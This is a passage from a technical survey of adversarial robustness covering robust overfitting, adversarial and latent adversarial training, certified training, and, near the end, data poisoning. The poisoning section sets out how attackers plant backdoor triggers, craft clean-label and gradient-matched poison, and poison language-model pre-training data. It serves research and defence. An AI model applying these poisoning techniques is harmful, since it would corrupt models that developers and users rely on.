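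The benefit of the shared features depends on comparing the true class with one rival at a time. Suppose that each feature, when present, has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the attacker can change every feature by 0.4. The true class then beats a given rival 65.5% of the time without the shared features and 71.4% of the time with equal weight on them. But a prediction is correct only if the true class beats both rivals at once. This happens 65.5% of the time without the shared features, because the same event decides both comparisons, and 57.4% of the time with them. Dropping the shared features in training therefore improves accuracy under an attack of this size, and the model does not establish that losing them causes robust overfitting.

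Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, focus on particular training images instead. For each of several architectures, they trained 60 networks, using six robust training methods and ten random seeds, and examined each network at its peak performance. All 60 ResNet-18s misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The number was 8,979 for the small MobileNet-V2 and 1,559 for a large WideResNet, a residual network with many features per layer. Since larger networks learn most of these images, wrong labels cannot be the main reason smaller ones fail on them. Lee and Chung call the images robustly unlearnable for a given architecture.

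Lee and Chung's explanation is that training keeps pushing the network towards a confident prediction of the label, even on an image whose robust features it cannot represent. The gradient on that image therefore persists, and the network eventually fits the label by memorising incidental detail, which an attacker can exploit on other images. To test this, they took the images that ResNet-18 could learn and replaced up to 20% of them with unlearnable ones. The more they replaced, the lower the robust test accuracy and the wider the gap between training and test.

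This account also helps explain why a more robust "teacher" network often produces a less robust "student" in adversarial distillation, where the student learns to reproduce an already robust teacher's probabilities on attacked inputs. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to a class's score is the student's probability for that class minus the target. If a student that has learned nothing about an image gives each of two classes 0.5, a confident teacher's target of 1 produces a gradient of −0.5, while an uncertain teacher's target of 0.5 produces a gradient of zero.

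Lee and Chung compared two such teachers, measuring uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 for a fully confident prediction and 2.30 for an even spread over ten classes. The student figures are averages over five distillation methods.

| Teacher's average entropy on unlearnable images | Student's final accuracy under AutoAttack | Drop in robust accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.059 | 40.7% | 7.23 points |
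| 1.882 | 50.6% | 0.53 points |

The two teachers also differ in architecture and training, so the table alone does not isolate the effect of uncertainty. Lee and Chung's theory explains the mechanism better, but it assumes the key limitation by forcing the student to ignore one feature. For that model, they prove that robust test error approaches zero when every example is learnable and is about one half or more when a few examples are not.

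The two explanations are compatible. Softer labels can both preserve shared features and reduce the pressure to memorise. A teacher with an entropy of 0.059 supplies almost hard labels, so it should help little under either explanation. But robust overfitting also appeared in Lee and Chung's artificial data, which has only two classes and no feature shared between them, so it can occur without the loss of cross-class features. The replacement experiment is also more direct evidence than a correlation. On present evidence, hard images are therefore the better supported cause.

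As in Lee and Chung's theory, overfitting does no harm when every training example contains something the network can learn robustly. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified transformer on data in which every example contains a clear signal and noise. If the signal is strong enough, adversarial training can bring the robust training loss close to zero and still give a low robust test error. Under moderate attacks, the network doesn't learn where to direct its attention and behaves like a linear model, but it can still be robust. The guarantee no longer holds when the perturbation is as large as the signal.

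### From 44% to 75% on CIFAR-10

The main advance since 2017 has come from training on more images. In 2021, Gowal and colleagues added images from diffusion models, which generate them by removing noise step by step. Wang and colleagues (2023) used a better diffusion model, and Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) used more images that were also more realistic. Wu and colleagues then replaced the usual WideResNet with a vision transformer. The table gives accuracy at ε = 8/255 in the infinity-norm.

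| Work | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | none | 87.3% | 44.0% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 100 million | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 50 million | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 300 million | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 50 million | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The 2025 paper's results suggest that longer training improved accuracy more than the transformer did, although the title credits the transformer. On the same 50 million images and for the same 2,000 epochs, a transformer with 85 million weights reached 71.3%, against 70.7% for a WideResNet with 267 million, so it was clearly more efficient but only slightly more accurate. Enlarging the transformer to 302 million weights added 0.9 points, and training it for 10,000 epochs instead of 2,000 added another 2.8.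 The fairest comparison is with Bartoldson and colleagues, who also trained for 10,000 epochs. The transformer beat their network by 1.3 points, with fewer and less realistic images.

### Why generated images help

Wu and colleagues also varied the share of generated images while keeping the network and the length of training fixed. To save computation, they measured robust accuracy with 40 steps of PGD, so their figures cannot be compared with results under AutoAttack.

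| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 40 steps of PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 62.6% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

A network trained only on generated images did almost as well as one trained on the best mixture of real and generated images. The generator had learned only from the CIFAR-10 training set, so it added variety but no new photographs. If an epoch again means 50,000 images, training on real images alone used each one 1,000 times. With 90% generated images, training used each real image about 100 times and most generated images once or not at all, which left little opportunity to memorise them. Wu and colleagues used the final version of each network without early stopping, so robust overfitting had apparently ceased to be a serious problem.

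Researchers usually credit the realism of the images. Huang, Chen and Lin question this in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), citing a finding that classifiers label diffusion images more easily than real ones. This finding would also fit Lee and Chung's account, because an easier training set should contain fewer unlearnable images, but nobody has tested the connection directly.

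Huang and colleagues use the diffusion model in a second way. While generating or cleaning an image, the model computes internal activations that describe its content. During adversarial training, they pass the classifier's activations on the attacked image through a small extra network and compare the result with the diffusion model's activations on a slightly noisy version of the original. The training loss becomes

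adversarial loss − 1.2 × the cosine similarity of the two sets of activations.

The extra network and the diffusion model are discarded after training, so the classifier runs as fast as before. The method raised both kinds of accuracy in every reported setting, but it gained less where generated images were already plentiful. Under AutoAttack, a WideResNet trained without generated images improved from 55.3% to 57.7%, while a similar one trained with 20 million generated images improved from 67.3% to 67.9%. The best CIFAR-10 result, 72.0%, was below the 74.97% achieved by Wu and colleagues, but it came from a transformer less than a third the size of their largest.

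Huang and colleagues also tried replacing the diffusion model as the guide with an encoder of the same architecture that had learned to classify noisy images rather than to remove the noise. In a setting where the diffusion model raised robust accuracy from 63.4% to 64.1%, this encoder lowered it to 62.6%. Training on noisy images is therefore not enough, and the benefit depends on learning to generate images.

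### A ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robust accuracy grows with network size, data and computation, and extrapolated the trend. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result as robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levelling off near 90%, partly because some attacked images also fool people. AutoAttack keeps the original label for these images, so it marks a network wrong for giving the same label a person would.

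The estimate is compatible with the wide separation that Yang and colleagues found between CIFAR-10 classes. They compared photographs with one another, but an attack can turn a blurry photograph into an ambiguous image that resembles no other photograph in the collection. The precise ceiling is uncertain because the estimate extends a trend well beyond the 74% that Bartoldson and colleagues achieved. If the estimate is roughly right, the best network in the table is still about 15 points below the ceiling.

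### Other attacks, larger images and clean accuracy

A network trained for one perturbation set is only partly robust outside it. One transformer trained at 8/255 in the infinity-norm had 71.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at that limit. Huang and colleagues measured its accuracy at 72.0% under a Euclidean limit of 0.5. Wu and colleagues trained the same architecture for that Euclidean limit and reached 85.4%. Neither set contains the other. The infinity-norm set allows changes with a Euclidean length of up to 1.74, spread over all 3,072 values, whereas the Euclidean set allows a single value to change by 0.5, which is half of that value's range.

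Changes that cannot be described by a small norm cause similar difficulty. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned networks on photographs partly covered by translucent geometric patterns. The networks became more robust to patterns with a new structure but not to the same kinds of pattern in new colours. Six people who took a simplified version of the test got more than 93% right even with the heaviest overlay.

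Adversarial training now reduces clean accuracy much less than it once did. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on clean images, well below the about 95% of an ordinary network. The best adversarially trained transformer now scores 95.76%. This comparison somewhat favours adversarial training, because an ordinary network could also benefit from 50 million generated images and longer training. Still, any unavoidable conflict between accuracy and robustness on CIFAR-10 must be much smaller than the early results suggested.

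Accuracy remains lower on harder datasets. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, Wu and colleagues report 82.5% clean accuracy and 44.1% under AutoAttack at 8/255. On ImageNet, the usual limit is 4/255. Huang and colleagues started from networks already trained on a much larger image dataset and added four million generated images. Their most robust network had 76.3% clean accuracy and 56.4% under AutoAttack, so it still misclassified more than two in five images under attack, even with changes half the size of those allowed on CIFAR-10.

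### Adversarial training of language models

Because PGD cannot make tiny changes to a prompt, a trainer has to search for adversarial wording at every update, which is slow, or attack the continuous numbers inside the model. A language model turns each symbol into a vector and passes the vectors through many layers. Let h(x) be the vectors at a chosen layer and g the rest of the model. Latent adversarial training minimises the average over training pairs of

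the largest value of ℓ(g(h(x) + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Gradient steps can search this set efficiently, and the trainer teaches the model to give the desired answer, such as a refusal, despite the perturbation. But there may be no prompt that produces the perturbed vectors, and a real attack that changes the prompt's wording may move the vectors further than ε. Robustness to internal perturbations therefore does not guarantee robustness to text attacks, which the trainer has to test separately.

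Theoretical work on adversarial training for transformers has begun with simplified models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. Fu and colleagues (2025), cited in Zhang and colleagues' 2026 paper on vision transformers, found that training on short adversarial additions to a prompt can protect against longer ones. This is useful because short additions take less computation to find. The analysis covers only linear attention, so the same effect in a full language model is plausible but unproven.

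According to research that Zimmerli and colleagues review, larger language models are more accurate on ordinary tasks but not consistently more robust. For a model of fixed size, extra computation has so far helped attackers more than defenders. But larger models gain more from defensive training, so the advantage could shift towards defenders as models grow.

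## Training for provable robustness

Adversarial training lowers the loss at the inputs an attack finds, but the attack may miss worse ones, so a failed attack proves nothing. For any training pair,

loss found by an attack ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ any valid upper bound.

A proof of robustness needs an upper bound on the loss over the whole perturbation set. If this bound is a differentiable function of the weights, a trainer can minimise it by gradient descent instead of the loss on adversarial examples found by an attack. Researchers call this certified training.

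Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network is proven to classify correctly under every allowed perturbation. True robust accuracy on the same inputs lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network to withstand perturbations of up to 2/255 in the infinity-norm. A verifier, a program that searches for proofs, certified 65.1% of the test images, and the network classified 68.4% correctly under AutoAttack.

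### What a certificate promises

A certificate guarantees that one network with fixed weights predicts the same class for one input under every perturbation in a given set. Because the proof does not depend on how an attacker searches the set, the guarantee covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network confidently labels a frog "truck", the certificate guarantees only that small changes to the image will not alter the wrong label. Certified accuracy excludes such cases because test images have known labels, but a user with a new, unlabelled image cannot tell whether the certified label is correct.

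A certificate for small changes in pixel values does not cover a rotation of a few degrees. An input without a certificate may still be robust, because the bound may be too loose to prove it. If someone has corrupted the training data, the certificate applies to the network trained on that data. Certificates against corrupted data need a different calculation. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), for example, bounds the weights during training.

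### Passing intervals through the layers

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest way to compute an upper bound on the loss. It starts with an interval for each input value and works out an interval for every neuron, one layer at a time. Let c be the list of interval centres and r the list of half-widths, which all equal ε at the input.

1. A linear layer with weights W and offsets b turns the centres into Wc + b and the half-widths into |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.
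2. A ReLU turns an interval from l to u into one from max(0, l) to max(0, u).
3. At the output, the lower limit of the correct class's score minus the upper limit of another class's score is a lower bound on its lead over that class.
4. Putting these lower bounds into the cross-entropy in place of the actual leads gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

If every lead has a lower bound above zero, the calculation proves that the prediction is robust.

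Suppose a neuron has weights (1, −2), no offset and the input (0.5, 0.2), with ε = 0.1. Its output range has centre 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 and half-width 0.1 × (1 + 2) = 0.3, so the output lies between −0.2 and 0.4. After the ReLU, it lies between 0 and 0.4. A second neuron with weights (1, −1) has an output between 0.1 and 0.5, which the ReLU leaves unchanged.

Suppose these two outputs are the scores of two classes and the second class is correct. The margin on the clean input is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, which gives a loss of 0.598. FGSM lowers the margin to 0.1 and raises the loss to 0.644. IBP guarantees that the margin is at least 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 and the loss is at most 0.854.

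### Why the intervals are too wide

In this example FGSM has found the true worst case, so the prediction is robust, but IBP fails to prove it. The bound of −0.3 combines the first neuron's maximum with the second's minimum. But the first neuron reaches its maximum of 0.4 only at the input (0.6, 0.1), where the second outputs 0.5. IBP keeps a separate interval for each neuron and does not account for their dependence on the same input.

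Each layer starts from the previous layer's intervals, so the error compounds with depth. In a layer with 100 inputs and randomly drawn weights of variance 2/100, a neuron's absolute weights add up to about 11, so the intervals become about 11 times as wide. The ReLU then roughly halves their width if they are centred near zero. After six such layers, the intervals are more than 30,000 times as wide as at the start, while the length of a typical random change stays about the same. Trainers therefore start with smaller weights and raise ε gradually from zero, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) explain in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*.

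Tighter methods keep track of how neurons depend on the input. A linear relaxation encloses each ReLU between straight lines. For an interval from −0.2 to 0.4, the line (2/3)(z + 0.2) is never below max(0, z). Replacing the first neuron's output with this line makes the bound on the margin a linear function of the two inputs:

x₁/3 + x₂/3 − 0.133.

Its lowest value, at (0.4, 0.1), is 0.033. Since this is positive, it proves robustness.

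A complete verifier can go further by considering separately the cases where the first neuron is on and off. The margin is x₂ in one case and x₁ − x₂ in the other, and it is at least 0.1 in both.

| Method | Lower bound on the margin | Proves robustness |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | −0.3 | no |
| Linear relaxation | 0.033 | yes |
| Splitting into two cases | 0.1, the exact value | yes |

Splitting on k neurons that might be on or off can produce 2ᵏ cases. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network, and researchers usually set a time limit for each image. Melis and colleagues allowed 1,000 seconds per image for five adversarially trained networks and certified none of the first ten images for any network. They report the certified accuracy of these networks as approximately zero, though ten failures for a single network are compatible with a true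 certified accuracy of up to about 26%.

### Why tighter bounds can make training worse

Experiments have consistently found that training with IBP beats training with linear relaxations, although linear relaxations ought to do better. One explanation, from Jovanović and colleagues, is that tighter relaxations make the training objective discontinuous and harder to optimise.

The linear lower bound on a ReLU can jump. A common rule sets this bound to the line z when the interval for z extends further above zero than below it, and to the constant 0 otherwise. For an interval from −0.30 to 0.31, the bound at the left end is −0.30. If a small weight update shifts the interval to −0.31 to 0.30, the bound at the left end jumps to 0. The gradient before the update does not reflect this jump.

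Mao, Müller and colleagues (2024) found that training with IBP also makes IBP's bounds tighter. Lowering the IBP loss requires weights for which the separate intervals lose little information. The looseness of IBP on an ordinary network therefore matters less than it seems, but the restriction on the weights lowers accuracy. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, a network trained with IBP alone had 67.5% clean accuracy and 56.0% certified accuracy. An adversarially trained network of the same architecture had 88.7% clean accuracy.

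### Mixing attacks and bounds

Recent methods reduce this cost by using IBP for only part of the objective:

- SABR runs an attack, then computes IBP bounds over a small box around the attacked input, inside the full perturbation set.
- TAPS uses IBP for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest.
- MTL-IBP minimises (1 − α) × the attacked loss + α × the IBP loss.
- AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, replaces the attacked loss in this sum with adversarial distillation from an adversarially trained teacher.

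With α = 0.1, the MTL-IBP loss in the worked example is 0.9 × 0.644 + 0.1 × 0.854 = 0.665. None of these losses is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but the certificates remain valid because a verifier checks the trained network.

The best value of α, the weight on IBP, can be small. Melis and colleagues tried values from 0.0005 to 0.05 on Tiny ImageNet. As they lowered α, clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply because the verifier could prove too few predictions robust.

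At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, AD-CERT reached 79.2% clean and 65.1% certified accuracy, well above IBP alone. The differences between the mixed methods are harder to interpret. AD-CERT improved on the best earlier ReLU networks by an average of 0.37 points on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, but Kaulen and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 0.5 points between runs that differed only in random seed. They also retuned the older methods and raised the certified accuracy of MTL-IBP on Tiny ImageNet from 27.7% to 30.7%, above AD-CERT's 28.2%. Many published results are probably too high, because researchers often choose settings on the test set. When Kaulen and colleagues chose them on held-out training images, the results were worse.

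Certified accuracy at a perturbation radius of 8/255 has barely improved, from 35.0% with IBP alone in 2021 to 35.8% with AD-CERT in 2026. Better verifiers could add little to AD-CERT's figure, because its network classified only 36.7% of images correctly under AutoAttack. The main loss occurs in training. The network's teacher, which had the same architecture, scored 73.6% on clean images and 42.0% under AutoAttack, compared with 53.7% and 36.7% for the AD-CERT network.

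### Voting under random noise

In randomised smoothing, the trainer adds fresh Gaussian noise to each training input and minimises the average loss on the noisy copies. At test time, the smoothed classifier outputs the class that the network predicts most often on copies of the input with the same kind of noise. The method does not compute bounds inside the network, and it works with any architecture.

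Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the network predicts class A on noisy copies of x with probability at least p > 1/2. How far must an attacker move x before A can lose its majority?

1. Let S be the set of all inputs that the network labels A. Noise centred at x lands in S with probability at least p. The attacker moves the centre by δ and wants this probability to fall to one half.
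2. Moving the centre makes points further along the direction of δ more likely and points behind it less likely. The worst case is therefore a set S that lies entirely behind a flat surface perpendicular to δ. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, makes this step exact.
3. For such a set to have probability p, the surface must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) ahead of x. As before, Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below z.
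4. After the move, the surface is only σΦ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖ ahead of the centre, so the probability of A is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). It stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

Hence

certified radius = σ Φ⁻¹(p), in the Euclidean norm.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. This one-sided form allows for all the remaining votes going to a single rival. If the strongest rival has a probability of at most q, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). With σ = 0.5, p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, this gives 0.38, compared with 0.13 for the one-sided form.

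Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so the certifier estimates it by sampling. A small first sample selects the class, and a separate, larger sample gives a lower confidence bound on its probability. Certifying one input usually takes 100,000 noisy copies, each requiring a forward pass, at 99.9% confidence. The lower bound reaches 0.9 if about 90,300 of those copies are assigned to the selected class. With 1,000 copies, about 930 would have to be.

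The certificate is probabilistic, with up to a 0.1% chance for each input that the sample overstates p and the radius is too large. It applies to the ideal majority vote, which a deployed system can only approximate with a finite number of copies.

Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the lower bound on p is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.81σ. With σ = 0.25, no input can have a certified radius above 0.95. The MNIST results in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) are consistent with this limit. Ordinary smoothing with σ = 0.25 certified 69.0% of digits at a radius of 0.75 and none at 1.0. With σ = 0.5, it certified 70.6% at 1.0.

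More noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to recognise. One remedy is to denoise each copy with a diffusion model before classifying it. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) combined this approach with an ImageNet classifier that had 88.6% accuracy on its own. The combined system's clean accuracy was 70%, 60% and 48% in the three noise settings tested.

A given Euclidean radius also gives weaker protection against infinity-norm attacks as images grow. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.64 covers changes of up to 2.9/255 in every colour value at once. On an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels, it covers only 0.42/255.

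### Limiting sensitivity by design

A network with a known Lipschitz constant can produce a certificate in a single forward pass. If the constant is L in the Euclidean norm, a change of length r moves the list of scores by at most Lr. The difference between two scores can then change by at most √2·Lr, so the prediction cannot change within

certified radius = m / (√2·L),

where m is the lead of the predicted class over the next best. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 multiplies both m and L by 1,000 and leaves the radius unchanged, so the rescaling that hid the gradient from attacks earlier has no effect here.

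Virmaux and Scaman (2018), cited in *LiST* (2026), showed that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound, but it is often very loose. A linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input, and a ReLU's is 1. Ten linear layers that can each double an input's length give a bound of 1,024. With that bound, a margin of 5 would certify a radius of only 0.0035.

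Designers therefore build networks from layers with a constant of 1, often using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect an input without changing its length. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep the matrices orthogonal during training:

- A penalty in the loss pulls the weights towards orthogonality but does not guarantee it.
- A formula converts unrestricted parameters into an orthogonal matrix. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is always orthogonal, and for a 2 by 2 matrix it is a rotation.
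- An optimiser moves the weights only along the set of orthogonal matrices.

A Lipschitz constant of 1 does not guarantee useful certificates, because the margins may be tiny. Certifying a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14) requires a margin of 0.2, and a radius of 1 requires 1.41. The training loss therefore has to favour margins of the required size. One method subtracts a fixed amount from the correct class's score before computing the cross-entropy.

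In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used the third approach to train networks with up to two billion weights. They also replaced convolutions with shifts, which move some of the features to neighbouring positions in the image. They proved that, when images wrap around at the edges, a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, with or without a change of sign. On a subset of ImageNet with 400 classes, making a 32-layer network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

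On CIFAR-10, enlarging the network further raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, which Hu and colleagues identify as robust overfitting. Adding images generated by a diffusion model helped, as it does in adversarial training.

### The best certified results

The table lists leading results published in 2025 and 2026, along with SortNet, an earlier network whose sensitivity is bounded in the infinity-norm.

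| Method | Dataset | Perturbation set | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SortNet | CIFAR-10 | infinity-norm, 8/255 | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| AD-CERT | CIFAR-10 | infinity-norm, 8/255 | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| AD-CERT | CIFAR-10 | infinity-norm, 2/255 | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | Tiny ImageNet | infinity-norm, 1/255 | 39.8% | 30.7% |
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
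| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | Euclidean, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt, trained for a larger radius | ImageNet | Euclidean, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

LipNeXt's 81.7% applies to a small perturbation set. Changing a single colour value by 36 of its 255 steps uses up the whole limit, and spreading the change evenly over a CIFAR-10 image allows only 0.65 steps per value. The result at 108/255 is easier to compare with the interval methods, because that Euclidean limit includes every change of up to 1.95/255 in the infinity-norm. LipNeXt therefore certifies at least 55.8% of images at this infinity-norm limit, while AD-CERT certifies 65.1% at a slightly larger one. LipNeXt's clean accuracy is 13.5 points higher. However, LipNeXt has 512 million weights and used generated images, while AD-CERT used a seven-layer convolutional network and no generated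 images, so these results do not show which approach is better.

Smoothing has higher clean accuracy on ImageNet (up to 70% in the diffusion experiments, compared with 57% for LipNeXt), but it needs many forward passes for each prediction and gives only probabilistic guarantees.

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the highest certified accuracy in the table is 40.4%, while the best adversarially trained network reaches about 75% under AutoAttack, with no proof of robustness. That network is a transformer, an architecture especially hard to certify. A standard attention layer has no finite Lipschitz constant, because it multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

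## Attacks on the training data and learners that resist them

A robustness certificate describes a network with fixed weights, which were learned from training data. Developers collect this data from web pages, user accounts and contractors, so an outsider can often add examples. Data poisoning means changing or adding training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. ERM is vulnerable to poisoning because it minimises the average loss, and a single extreme value can shift an average a lot.

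### One example against ninety-nine

Suppose a learner summarises 100 numbers by a single number t. Ninety-nine are 0, and an attacker sets the last to 1,000. If the loss is the squared error (t − x)², the best t is the mean, which is 10. If the loss is the absolute error |t − x|, the best t is the median, which is 0. Raising the attacker's number to a million moves the mean to 10,000 and leaves the median at 0.

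The derivatives of the two losses explain the difference. Under the squared loss, each number pulls t towards itself with a force of 2|t − x|, so at t = 0 the attacker's number pulls with a force of 2,000 and the others do not pull. Under the absolute loss, every number pulls with a force of 1, however far away it is, so the other 99 numbers outweigh the attacker's. The attacker has to supply about half of the numbers to move the median.

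Cross-entropy falls between the two. In logistic regression, the gradient on one example is −yx/(1 + exp(m)), which is never longer than x. This limits the effect of a wrong label, but the limit grows with the length of the input. Suppose a model has one weight w and no offset, and is trained on 99 clean examples with x = 1 and label +1, plus one poisoned example with x = 1,000 and label −1. At w = 0, the poisoned example's gradient has size 500 and pushes w down, while the clean examples' combined gradient has size 49.5 and pushes w up. Training ends at a slightly negative w, about −0.003, and the model gets all 99 clean examples wrong. If the learner rejects inputs of length above 1, the attacker's best example leaves w at 4.6, and the model gets all 99 right.

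### A problem with two levels

Let C be the clean examples and P the poisoned ones. Let A(θ) be the attacker's loss, which is low when the model with weights θ behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker then tries to solve

minimise A(θ̂) over P, where θ̂ minimises the average training loss on C and P together.

The attacker controls P but not θ̂, which someone else computes by minimisation. Evaluating each candidate P therefore requires a new training run, and P may contain thousands of adjustable numbers.

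Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, sort attacks by their goal, which in this formula only changes A:

- To lower overall accuracy, the attacker makes A the negative of the average loss on ordinary test examples.
- To cause an error on one chosen input, the attacker makes A the loss on that input with a wrong label. Test accuracy hardly changes.
- To plant a backdoor, the attacker makes A the average loss on inputs that contain a trigger, such as a white patch or a particular phrase, with the label that the attacker wants. The model should behave normally on everything else.

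Some attackers leave the training labels correct. Zhao and colleagues describe one such method, feature collision, which alters a training image until its features resemble those of an input the attacker has chosen. The network then tends to give that input the altered image's label, and a person who checks the labels finds nothing wrong.

### The influence of one example

An attacker can avoid retraining by estimating how far a new example z would move the weights. Suppose θ̂ minimises the average loss Rₙ on n examples, and add z with a small weight ε, where ε = 1/n corresponds to one ordinary example. The derivation takes three steps:

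1. At the new minimum θ, the gradient is zero: ∇Rₙ(θ) + ε∇ℓ(z; θ) = 0.
2. The gradient of Rₙ is zero at θ̂, so close to θ̂ it is approximately H(θ − θ̂), where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of Rₙ at θ̂.
3. Substituting this and ignoring terms in ε² gives H(θ − θ̂) + ε∇ℓ(z; θ̂) ≈ 0.

Hence

θ − θ̂ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ̂).

The formula is called the influence function. In the example of the 100 numbers, the 99 zeros give θ̂ = 0 and H = 2, and the gradient at the attacker's number is −2,000. The predicted shift is (1/99) × (1/2) × 2,000 = 10.1, and the true shift is 10. The attacker's loss changes by about −ε ∇A·H⁻¹∇ℓ(z; θ̂), and the attacker can improve z by following the gradient of this expression.

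Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) prove in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that when a whole distribution of poison makes up a share ε of the data, the weights move by an amount proportional to ε. The proof assumes that the losses are analytic (equal to their power series) near the clean solution, that the gradient there is exactly zero, and that the Hessian H has only positive eigenvalues. If the clean solution also minimises the risk on clean data, the risk has zero slope there, so the harm grows as ε² and doubling the poison's share quadruples it.

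Halder and colleagues compared this prediction with results from language models they trained on partly corrupted text. The harm scaled as a non-integer power of ε, and the exponent changed with model size and training time. This mismatch suggests that real training violates at least one of the theorem's assumptions. It does not refute the formula on its own, because the theorem covers only very small shares of poison and these runs used larger shares than backdoor attacks do.

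Deep networks are likely to violate these assumptions because many settings of the weights fit the data equally well, so H has zero eigenvalues and no inverse. For example, when the earlier linear model is trained on the single pair x = (2, 1) with target 1, SGD started at zero ends at the weights (0.4, 0.2). If a second pair, x = (0, 1) with target 5, is added, only the weights (−2, 5) fit both pairs, so the minimiser jumps there however small a weight ε the new pair has in the loss. The shift is therefore not proportional to ε, although SGD takes longer to learn a lightly weighted pair.

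Trainers also stop before the gradient reaches zero, and a different random start can change the solution more than one example does. The size of H is another obstacle. For the network of 1.65 million weights that fitted random labels, H would have about 2.7 trillion entries, and the computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of weights. Practical methods approximate H⁻¹, so the influence they calculate is also approximate.

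### Following the training steps instead

Unrolled training does not assume that training has reached a minimum. It treats a number of SGD steps as one long calculation whose inputs include the poisoned examples, and backpropagates A through all the steps. This gives the exact gradient for those steps and that random start. But memory and time grow with the number of steps, so attackers unroll only a few and hope that the poison still works over a full run. *The Hammer and the Nut* (Cinà, Biggio and colleagues, 2021) reports that a related method, back-gradient optimisation, made attacks on small deep networks practical.

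Gradient matching is cheaper still. One SGD step on a poisoned example z changes the weights by −η∇ℓ(z; θ), so it changes the attacker's loss by about

−η ∇A(θ)·∇ℓ(z; θ).

For a training gradient of a given length, a small gradient descent step lowers A most when that gradient points the same way as ∇A. The attacker therefore adjusts the poisoned examples to align their training gradient with ∇A, usually by maximising cosine similarity. The trainer then lowers A as a side effect of lowering the training loss. The method needs neither H⁻¹ nor a full training run for each candidate, but it matches gradients at particular weights, and the victim's network may have quite different weights during training.

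### Simple attacks on linear models

Cinà and colleagues asked whether poisoning attacks need bilevel optimisation. Their heuristic puts poisoned examples where one class is densest and gives them the other class's label. It makes each poisoned example by mixing a few real examples of the first class, adjusting the proportions to raise the estimated density. The attacker needs only a separate sample of similar data, not access to the model or its training set.

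On pairs of MNIST and CIFAR-10 classes, the heuristic lowered the accuracy of linear classifiers about as much as the two-level attacks did, and sometimes more. It did so even though the choice looks poor in a two-dimensional example, where the two-level problem favours points far away in a corner. The table gives average times for poison making up 20% of the training set, with ranges covering two pairs of classes and two regularisation strengths.

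| Model and data | Two-level attack | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, MNIST | 123 to 168 seconds | about 11 seconds |
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 261 to 460 seconds | about 11 seconds |
| Support vector machine, CIFAR-10 | 40 to 116 seconds | 6 to 7 seconds |
| Logistic regression, CIFAR-10 | 6,386 to 17,789 seconds | 7 to 9 seconds |

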